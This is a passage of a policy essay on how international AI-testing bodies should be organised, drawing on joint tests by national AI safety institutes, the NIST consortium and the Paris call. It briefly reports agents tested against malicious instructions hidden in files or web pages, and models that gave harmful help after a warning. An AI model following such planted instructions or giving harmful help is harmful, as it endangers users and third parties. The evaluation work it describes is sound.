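Their external costs are only those borne by members of the group. If 12 developers unanimously agree to drop a difficult test, none of them bears an external cost, even though the public may be harmed.

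### The 2024 pilot test

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the EU, shows how this works among real institutes. It published three joint tests under its earlier name, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The tests were meant to improve testing methods, not to certify models.

In the first, in October and November 2024, institutes from the US, the UK and Singapore tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. They used three public benchmarks, on school mathematics, reading comprehension and general knowledge in 14 languages. Their experts met weekly, but the results still differed, as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) reported:

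| Benchmark | Singapore | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 89.9%, corrected to 96.2% | 94.8% | 96.4% |
| Reading comprehension (score out of 100) | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 |

All three institutes had given the model eight worked examples in mathematics. After sharing code and reviewing the transcripts together, they traced the gap to how their software read the model's answers and how much text they let the model write while reasoning.

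The differences in reading comprehension were deliberate. The US institute had the model reason step by step and spent extra time improving its instructions, while the other two used basic instructions. If a body had set a pass mark of 80, the same model would have passed in the US and failed in the UK and Singapore. Skilled institutes can therefore disagree for reasons unrelated to the model, and a vote among them wouldn't reveal those reasons.

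Only the US ran the test in 14 languages. The model did much worse in Yoruba and Swahili than in English, though this may be partly because the worked examples were in English for every language. The institutes concluded that they needed help from native speakers.

### What native speakers found in 2025

The next exercise brought in those speakers. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how institutes from eight countries and the EU tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. The institutes translated over 6,000 prompts covering privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaks.

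Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages. A third AI model judged whether each response was acceptable, and then people who knew the language made their own judgments. The human reviewers found an average of 85.1% of one model's responses acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Results in other languages were mostly somewhat worse than in English, but within about 10–15% of the English results.

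The automated judge disagreed with the human reviewers on more than 5% of responses in six of the ten languages. The rate was 18.9% in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. They disagreed most often when the model began with a warning and then gave harmful help anyway. In one case, a user asked about running a DNA test on a lock of hair from a named man at a named address. The model explained what the test required and suggested consulting a lawyer. The judge accepted the response because of the warning, but the human reviewer didn't.

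The reviewers also noticed problems that a tester who knew only English would probably have missed:

- An answer in Telugu about a Japanese man's family drifted into nonsense and then into an English biography of the actress Reese Witherspoon.
- Machine translation often confused Cantonese with Mandarin, so the Cantonese prompts needed heavy editing.
- One prompt was meant to test whether the models would help infringe the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The Canadian reviewers pointed out that the copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so the request was legal there.
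- In French, Japanese, Korean and Farsi, models often avoided a direct refusal, which would have seemed impolite.

English wasn't always the safest language either. On privacy, the two models did about 8 and 14 points worse in English than in their best other language.

These figures are rough because they come from one run per language and most languages had few reviewers. The findings about translation and law don't depend on the exact percentages.

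A separate part of the exercise tested Mistral Large's hacking abilities, using a public benchmark and one that France had developed internally. This time the institutes agreed on the instructions before they started. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) says this saved time when reviewing the results. Agreeing on methods early seems to have taken less time than the debugging in the pilot, though nobody published the hours spent on either.

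### Testing agents in nine languages

The third exercise, whose results came out in July 2025, was the largest. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on its tests of AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. The same nine participants returned, without the US. They dropped Cantonese and Malay and added Hindi, which left English and eight other languages.

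In the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, two models each attempted 156 tasks per language. Some tasks were requests to do something harmful, some contained a malicious instruction hidden in a file or web page, and others were innocent but easy to handle unsafely. An agent passed a harmful task only if it refused outright. On average, the larger, closed model passed about 46% of tasks and the smaller, open-weight model about 23%.

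These pass rates don't measure safety alone, because an agent also failed if it couldn't complete an innocent task. In English, it failed to complete about 30% of those tasks.

Confusing ability with safety can also make a model look safer than it is. Canada's reviewers found that the smaller model passed 8 percentage points more of the information-leak tasks in Farsi than in English. They thought it was less able to follow malicious instructions in Farsi, not more careful. When it started on something harmful in Farsi, it often failed to finish. They expect the models to become less safe in Farsi as their Farsi improves. A body that looked only at the scores would have concluded that the smaller model was more careful in Farsi.

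Two AI models also judged the agents. One disagreed with human reviewers on 15–36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23–41%. Disagreement was generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The institutes could compare the two models' judgments, but both models tended to be more lenient than people, so they shared an error, as similar specialists might.

The UK led a part on hacking, in which it, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two open-weight models on 119 tasks, ten times each. They then changed one setting at a time. Raising the limit on the text an agent could use from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens produced almost no extra successes. Changing the randomness of the output affected one model much more than the other, and the testers suspected this was because the models' other settings differed. Someone who knew a developer's models well could have advised on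 this.

Faults in the test itself caused some of the failures. A search of the transcripts from one benchmark found possible technical faults, such as missing files, in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. In one task, the instructions gave the wrong name for a file, which directly caused four of ten attempts to fail. The agents could still have solved most of these tasks another way, so fixing the faults wouldn't have turned every failure into a success.

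### Who designed the tests and who ran them

Joining a test doesn't give a participant control over it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) records what each institute did in the three exercises. It counts an institute as a designer if the institute led part of an exercise or contributed something new, such as tasks or measures. Each count in the table is out of the number of exercises in which the institute had a recorded role.

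| Institute | Designed | Ran models | Led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| UK | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Australia | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | None |
| France | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 | None |
| Japan | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| US | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| South Korea | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | None |
| Kenya | 1 of 2 | None | None |
| EU AI Office | None | 1 of 2 | None |
| Canada | None | None | None |

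Kenya reviewed Kiswahili responses in the second exercise. In the third it also wrote ten new tasks about phishing, impersonation and other fraud. But Singapore ran those tasks on its own platform and decided how to score them. The automated judges did especially badly in Kiswahili. The published record doesn't show that Kenya could have repeated the test or checked a later version of the models.

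Canada, like Kenya, never ran the models, so national income doesn't explain the pattern. Adan and colleagues used only public documents, so they couldn't tell whether the two countries chose these roles or had no alternative. Dividing the work this way may also have been efficient. When three institutes ran the same test in the pilot, they got different scores and had to find out why. A single platform avoids that problem, but everyone then depends on its operator and is affected by the operator's mistakes.

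### What the ten members agreed on and left open

The members met in San Diego in December 2025 to compare what they had learned. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, by the UK's AI Security Institute, lists eight points of agreement. Evaluators should:

- state what an evaluation is for before running it
- report their methods so that others can repeat the work
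- decide whether they are measuring a model's best or typical performance, and set up the test accordingly
- check the quality of the test and its results
- describe each evaluation separately
- make the main findings understandable to non-specialists
- show how uncertain the results are and how far they apply to real use
- consider different languages and cultures

NIST (2026) called this consensus "preliminary". Most of the points are general enough that few testers would object to them. The harder questions stayed open: whether every evaluation needs a theory of how the measured ability could cause harm, what to test first when resources are limited, what to keep secret, how flexible report templates should be, and how to test a whole AI system instead of only the model inside it. Buchanan and Tullock would expect roughly this result from ten members who proceed by consensus.

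The members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science had finished their first joint guidance, *Best Practice* (2026), by the time they met in Seoul in July 2026. It covers automated evaluations, mostly of a model's capabilities. It leaves out red-teaming, tests of agents, assessments that need specialists in a field, and trials of how much a model helps its users. It also doesn't cover how to build a new evaluation or interpret the results. The guidance therefore omits much of what a testing body would need to decide whether a frontier model is dangerous.

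Several members published their own answers to the open questions. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), Singapore wrote about testing whole systems, Canada about what to disclose and France about priorities. The network plans to work on agents next. Letting one member draft an answer is quicker than negotiating among ten, but the result doesn't bind the others.

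### Separating four rights

Full membership usually combines the rights to be heard, to test models, to see sensitive results and to vote. A body can instead give each right to a different group of participants.

| Right | Who should have it | Main reason for the limit |
|---|---|---|
| To be heard | Anyone the models could affect, including groups outside the body | Staff need time to read and answer |
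| To test | Teams with proven knowledge of a risk, a language or a developer's systems | Access to models is costly and can leak secrets |
| To see sensitive results | The tested developer, the voters on that case, and a few officials or experts who need them | Each extra reader is another possible leak |
| To vote | Specialists on technical findings, and a broader group on priorities and acceptable risk, all without a stake in the case | Unskilled or conflicted votes make decisions worse, and larger groups take longer to agree |

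Suppose the body wants to know whether a model will help criminals defraud people in Kenya. Consumer groups and banks there can say which frauds do the most damage. Kenya's institute can write the tasks, run them on the model and judge the answers. If it discovers a jailbreak, the exact wording goes only to the developer and a handful of others. A few specialists without a stake in the developer then vote on whether the finding is sound, and a broader board decides how much fraud risk is acceptable.

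A testing body can give hundreds of organisations the right to be heard at little risk, and it can sometimes let many people test models too. In late 2024, Singapore's media and technology regulator and the non-profit Humane Intelligence had over 350 people in nine countries test four models for stereotypes, according to Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages Evaluation Report*. Testing for biological weapons has to be limited to far fewer people because, unlike testing for stereotypes, it requires secret information.

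Separating the rights protects secrets. If each organisation has a 2% yearly risk of a leak, as assumed earlier, a sensitive result has an 82% chance of staying secret for a year among ten organisations, but only a 30% chance among 60. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post by Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), similarly suggests different levels of detail for the public, for trusted bodies such as governments, and for developers. It says evaluators should tell the public how they built and checked a dangerous dataset even if they can't release its contents.

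The right to vote and the right to read sensitive results can't be separated completely. People can't vote responsibly on evidence they haven't seen, so those voting on a biological risk must be able to read the sensitive results. The broader board could work from a summary, but whoever writes it would have a lot of influence. Letting the board question the specialists and having the testers record any disagreement would reduce that influence.

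### The objection that consultation gives people no power

Most of the people affected would have a right to be heard but not to vote. Critics have good reason to be suspicious of this, because a body can listen and change nothing. Adan and colleagues argue that Kenya's growing role in the joint tests is an example of the "paradox of participation", the researcher Marie-Therese Png's term for formally including people from poorer countries in AI governance while excluding them from decisions about priorities and resources. Schmidt's theory also supports the objection, since consultation is part of procedure, and good procedure doesn't make up for missing participation.

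But a vote may not give people much power either. In a body of 41 members that decides by simple majority, one vote changes the result only if the other 40 split evenly. Even if those 40 voted by tossing coins, that would happen only about one time in eight. A country that can test a model on its own computers and publish the results could have more influence than one that is repeatedly outvoted.

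Adan and colleagues recommend rights of this kind. They want every participant to lead the work on at least one type of harm or task, including its scoring, and to have direct access to models on written, multi-year terms. They also want participants to be able to publish separately and keep using the tests they helped build. In the African projects they studied, teams that controlled an evaluation's design but not the computing power or model access never had more than partial independence. This result is partly true by definition, because Adan and colleagues count the ability to repeat a test as part of independence, but that ability matters to anyone who wants to check the body's claims.

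A body could also give consultation some force by adopting rules that require it to answer each proposal in writing within 60 days, publish how many it accepted, and repeat a test if, say, three outside groups present evidence that the test was faulty. If it accepted none of 50 proposals in a year, outsiders would know that consultation had little influence.

These measures answer the objection for technical findings, where a vote from someone who can't judge the evidence would make the decision worse, but not for decisions about which harms to test for and how much risk to accept. Specialists have no better claim to make those decisions than the people who bear the risk, so representatives of those people should have votes on them. Choosing the representatives is difficult, because a government may not speak for everyone in its country and a campaign group may speak only for its donors.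 A body could let the consulted groups elect members to some seats, and limit terms so that the same few organisations don't keep those seats.

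## Expanding, dividing or layering the body

A testing body's membership rarely stays the same, because new developers reach the frontier, governments ask to join, and members leave. Whoever runs the body needs to notice when it has become too small or too large, and should decide in advance how to respond.

### Signs that the size is wrong

The table gives a measure for each of the most likely signs. As far as public records show, no existing body publishes all of these measures.

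| Sign | Measure | What existing bodies publish |
|---|---|---|
| **Too small:** important models go untested | Share of frontier releases tested before launch | Apparently nobody; METR lists only its own reviews |
| Outsiders dismiss findings as partisan | Number of non-members that act on the findings | Apparently nobody |
| One member's exit would end the body | Largest member's share of the budget, testers and models | METR and the Frontier Model Forum name their kinds of funder, but apparently not each one's share |
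| **Too large:** results arrive late | Days from access to report | Dates for single exercises; OpenAI and Anthropic published seven or eight weeks after their 2025 tests ended |
| Publications become vaguer | Share that contain a test or threshold another team could use | Nobody, but outsiders can count for themselves |
| Members withhold sensitive material | Reports shared per member per year | The Frontier Model Forum gives the kinds of report but no count |
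| Secrets leak | Security incidents per year, and what they exposed | METR disclosed two incidents in August 2026 |

Some of these signs are ambiguous. Late results can mean that the body has too many members to consult or too few testers. If a report takes 90 days and testing took 70 of them, the body needs more testers, but if members spent 70 days commenting on drafts, too many people are approving reports. A fall in threat reports could mean that models have improved, but if it starts the month after a new member joins, the others probably don't trust that member.

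Coverage is also calculated from a small number of models. If developers release 20 frontier models a year, each untested one lowers coverage by five percentage points, so a body should look at a full year before it reacts. It should set its thresholds before it has any results, because members who like the current size will otherwise find reasons to ignore a bad figure.

### Broad agreements and demanding ones

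Adding members improves coverage but can weaken the rules, because the least willing members hold back the rest when everyone negotiates together. Political scientists describe this as a trade-off between an agreement's breadth and its depth, meaning how far it makes members depart from what they would have done anyway.

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998) that states cooperate more deeply when they join an agreement in stages than when they all join at the beginning. In their formal model, the most willing states start alone and admit others as those states become willing to accept the rules.

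A much simpler example shows why. Suppose six developers want different amounts of outside testing before each release: 10, 9, 8, 6, 5 and 4 weeks. They raise the requirement one week at a time, and any change needs three-quarters of the votes, which means five votes if all six negotiate together. A fifth week gets five votes but a sixth gets only four, so they stop at five weeks.

Now suppose the three most willing developers start alone. All three must agree on the length of testing, and the longest they all accept is eight weeks. The other three must then accept that rule or stay out. If each values membership enough to accept four more weeks of testing than it wants, they all join. They would like to shorten the tests, but they have three votes and need five. The body ends up with the same six members and eight weeks of testing instead of five.

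This result depends on the voting rule. If the body decided by simple majority and admitted two more reluctant developers, the reluctant developers would hold five of the eight votes and could cut the requirement.

The European Union has expanded in roughly this way, from six founding members to 27, and applicants have to adopt the existing body of EU law. But latecomers may reject rules they had no part in writing. For years India declined to join the Budapest Convention, a 2001 treaty on cybercrime, partly because it had not helped to draft it. More than 70 other countries joined, many of which had not helped to draft it either, so the objection doesn't always prevail. The objection matters most when the agreement needs the country or developer that raises it.

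In the example, six developers that each test for five weeks do 30 weeks of testing per round of releases. If the body starts with three founders that each test for eight weeks, the total is 24 weeks if all three latecomers refuse to join and 32 if one accepts. By this count, starting small is better as soon as one latecomer joins. But the first five weeks of testing an untested model will probably find more flaws than weeks six to eight on a model that testers already know well, so starting small may be better only if two or three latecomers join.

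Staged admission also takes time, and the developers left outside may be only months behind the founders. A testing body therefore can't expand over decades the way the EU did.

This conflicts with letting the founders' first rules expire after a year unless a wider membership renews them. Expiry gives latecomers a say, but it also lets them end a strict rule by refusing to renew it. One compromise is to require a three-quarters vote to reduce the minimum amount of testing, and let the other rules expire. Latecomers could then rewrite how the body tests open-weight models, for example, but couldn't easily shorten the tests.

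### The NIST consortium started broad

NIST took the opposite approach. It announced a consortium in November 2023 and gave organisations 75 days to apply, according to NIST. The AI Safety Institute Consortium launched in early 2024 with more than 200 members. They included state and local governments, nonprofits, and large companies such as Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, according to MeriTalk. METR and the Frontier Model Forum, itself a group of developers, also joined. The Forum's *FMF Joins USAISI Consortium as a Founding Member* describes the consortium's purpose as developing new methods and standards for measuring and assuring safety.

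The first five working groups covered risk management for generative AI, synthetic content, capability evaluations, red-teaming, and safety and security. In 2024 NIST published guidance on several of these subjects, including a guide to the risks of generative AI. It is hard to tell how much the consortium contributed, because NIST also used its own staff and public comments.

In May 2026, NIST renamed the consortium the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium, about a year after the AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. FedScoop describes the new name as part of a shift in approach under President Trump. According to ANSI's *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026), the consortium now concentrates on measurement, innovation and adoption, and its work includes promoting AI technology developed in the United States. Existing members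 didn't have to reapply, but they had to sign an amendment accepting the new scope.

NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* describes six task groups:

- draft standards for testing whether an AI system does what its designers intended
- tools for assessing AI's risks and effects
- gaps and open questions in the science of evaluation
- weaknesses of language models that matter for intelligence analysis, such as leaking sensitive information
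- templates for documenting datasets, models and tests
- ways of measuring chemical and biological risks, a group that NIST is restarting from the original consortium

In July 2026 NIST expected activities to "resume in earnest" in August, which implies they had slowed or stopped. Any organisation that can contribute expertise, products, data or models may still apply, including foreign ones, though NIST vets them first.

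A broad membership helps with several of these tasks. A documentation template is more useful if the companies that will fill it in and the local governments that will read it have both tried it. NIST passes its early drafts of standards, which it calls "zero drafts", to private standards organisations, and these should raise fewer unexpected objections to a draft that hundreds of organisations have already discussed. Each extra set of comments takes little time to read, and the work would continue if any one member left.

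But the consortium doesn't test models for its members. NIST states that it "does not evaluate commercial products under this Consortium". It also gives members an approved statement about their participation and forbids them to go beyond it. These limits protect public trust in NIST, but they also mean that customers can't use a company's membership to judge whether its models are safe.

Keeping track of who can take part takes work at this size. Everyone who contributes, even briefly, has to be named in their organisation's agreement with NIST. If 200 organisations each name five people and a fifth of them change jobs every year, NIST has to process 200 changes a year just to keep the agreements current.

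The US government uses a much narrower group for sensitive testing. The Testing Risks of AI for National Security Taskforce consists only of government agencies, including the Departments of Defense and Energy and the National Security Agency. NIST reports that it had participants from more than ten agencies by May 2026. This split suggests that officials didn't consider the open consortium suitable for classified knowledge.

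The consortium's size doesn't explain everything it hasn't done. NIST is not a regulator, so it might have avoided judging products even with ten members. The pause and the new mandate also had more to do with a change of government than with the consortium's size. A body can survive the loss of any member and still depend heavily on its sponsor, so the measure of the largest member's share should include the sponsor's money and staff.

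### The Paris text is open to anyone

The Paris call for AI safety and security has far fewer participants than the NIST consortium, but it is also designed to grow. It came from a meeting that President Macron of France hosted on 9 November 2026. His office's *Communiqué : réunion IA et sécurité* (Élysée, 2026) lists among the participants leaders from eight other countries, the US Treasury secretary and the heads of seven AI companies.

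Six governments signed: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the ten companies that signed: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. They include all seven companies at the meeting. Britain, Japan, Sierra Leone and the United States took part without signing.

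The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) begins its commitments with a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. Policymakers, researchers and developers are to build it on existing frameworks, with shared technical standards and tools. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) summarises the other main commitments:

- Developers will make it easier for qualified independent experts to evaluate their models, disclose known risks, and set up ways to shut the models down.
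- Evaluations will concentrate on cyberattacks, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on loss of control.
- Signatories will publish results that aren't sensitive in standard formats and collect them in a public directory.
- Signatories will strengthen early warnings and reports of serious incidents, and consider a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation.
- Governments will set up confidential channels for whistleblowers and clarify who is liable for large-scale harm.

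The directory could be the most useful part for judging a testing body's size. If it listed every frontier release, including those without a published result, anyone could calculate the share of models that independent experts had tested before launch. A directory containing only the results signatories chose to submit would show how much testing they do but not what they leave out.

The Élysée's communiqué has no timetable or sanctions system, according to Libnanews (2026). The French AI safety group CeSIA complained that the text lacks enforcement power, and Stanciuc notes that it sets no shared limits on risk. A developer could sign, spend two years discussing the framework, and still claim to be keeping its promise. The communiqué is therefore closer to the earlier example of six developers agreeing on the minimum nearly all of them will accept than to that of three agreeing on eight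 weeks.

The signatories also want to build on the International Network's methods, but only two of its nine member countries, Canada and France, signed. Singapore and the UK, the network's most active testers, did not. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported closer technical cooperation but said countries could take different approaches to monitoring models. The network could still supply the methods, but the signatories can't count on Singapore or the UK to run the tests.

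The text remains open to new signatories, so it could serve as the outer layer around a more demanding agreement. For example, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI could agree to test every release before launch and let other signatories join later on the same terms.

### A layered body with 20 members

A layered body can give demanding duties and access to secrets to only some of its members. The following design for six developers, four evaluators and ten governments combines Ostrom's nesting principle with separate participation rights. All its numbers and thresholds are illustrative.

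The body tests for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and fraud. Two evaluators cover each risk, using separate sets of secret questions. Each evaluator is responsible for two risks and never sees another's questions. The office assigns the work, and developers can't choose who tests them.

If each developer releases four models a year, the body has 24 models to test. Each model needs eight tests, which makes 192 tests a year. At ten person-weeks per test, the four evaluators need 40 testers, or ten each. At $300,000 per tester, this costs $12m a year, or $2m for each developer if they share the bill equally.

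| Participants | Secret tests | Full results | Summaries | Main responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four evaluators | Each holds only its own | For the tests they ran | All models | Sign the findings |
| Six developers | None | Their own models | Other members' models | Fix flaws and decide on releases |
| Three governments with trained testers | None | Serious findings on any model | All models | Check disputed findings and use their legal powers |
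| Seven other governments | None | None | All models | Vote with the other three on which risks to test for |

Full results include examples of what the model did, and the evaluator stops using any question that appears in them. Summaries give the method, the finding and its uncertainty, but leave out details that would help someone cause harm. The office writes threat reports on serious flaws for all six developers, and the public gets a shorter version of each summary. Groups outside the body can propose tests and challenge its priorities.

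For one serious biological finding, six organisations see the full results: the developer, two evaluators and three governments. If each has the 2% yearly risk of a leak assumed earlier, there is an 89% chance that the finding stays secret for a year. If all 20 members saw it, the chance would be 67%.

Coordination also takes less work here because each member deals mainly with the central office, as in the last column of the cost model. Twenty members dealing with each other directly could form 190 pairs.

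The body also needs to agree in advance on what would make it grow or divide:

| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| A non-member's model matches the best model of 12 months earlier | Its developer may join the tests without a vote |
| Coverage falls below 90% over a year | The office offers membership to the developer with the most untested models |
| Reports take more than 30 days for two quarters, mostly because of testing | The body hires testers or admits a fifth evaluator |
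| Reports take more than 30 days for two quarters, mostly because of approval | Each risk gets its own group, which approves its own reports |
| More than 12 organisations can see full results on one risk | The body divides access by narrower subjects |
| A government lends the body a trained tester and accepts the secrecy rules | It may see serious findings in full |

Suppose a seventh developer releases four frontier models in a year. Coverage falls to 24 of 28 frontier models, or 86%, so the office has to offer the developer membership. If it accepts, the body needs 32 more tests a year and about seven more testers. The developer's models come under the same rules as other members' models, but the developer doesn't see other members' full results.

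Dividing the body by risk is better than dividing it by developer. If three developers formed one body and three formed another, each body would have a reason to make its tests a little easier than its competitor's. When groups specialise in different risks, every model still has to go through every group's tests.

### What the layers cost

One drawback is overlapping mandates. Anthropic and OpenAI already belong to the Frontier Model Forum, signed the Paris text and the White House accord, and are founders of the planned Standards Authority. A serious flaw in one of their models could eventually require four different reports. If each report takes two person-weeks and a developer has 12 such flaws a year, it spends 96 person-weeks on reporting, the equivalent of two full-time staff. A shared format could remove most of the repetition, but the bodies would still have to agree on which of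 them investigates.

Developers may also choose the easiest testing body. Suppose one body catches 75% of seriously flawed models and another catches 50%. If a certificate from either is enough, a developer that wants a quick release will choose the second, and half of its flawed models will get through instead of a quarter. If the developer needed both certificates and the two bodies made unrelated mistakes, only an eighth would get through, but it would pay for two sets of tests. Within the layered body, assigning evaluators centrally prevents developers from choosing the easiest one. A developer could still leave for another body, but the layered body can publish that the developer withdrew a model before its tests were complete.

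The most dangerous drawback may be unclear responsibility. A warning might have to pass from an evaluator to the office, from the office to a government's testers, and from them to an official who can order a model off the market. If each of these three steps independently works on time in 95% of cases, the warning arrives on time in about 86%. When a warning is late, each participant can say it did its part or was waiting for someone else.

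The body can reduce this risk by giving every decision one owner and a deadline. For example, it could require an evaluator that finds a serious danger to tell the developer and the three governments directly within 24 hours, without waiting for the office to write a summary. The developer would then have to fix the flaw, withdraw the model or explain in writing why it was doing neither. These rules would not give the body power over a developer that refuses, so at least one of the governments needs the legal authority to act.

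A body with three developers and one evaluator doesn't need these layers, because its members can all meet in one room. It can add them later, when governments or rival developers want to join and the founders aren't willing to show the newcomers everything.
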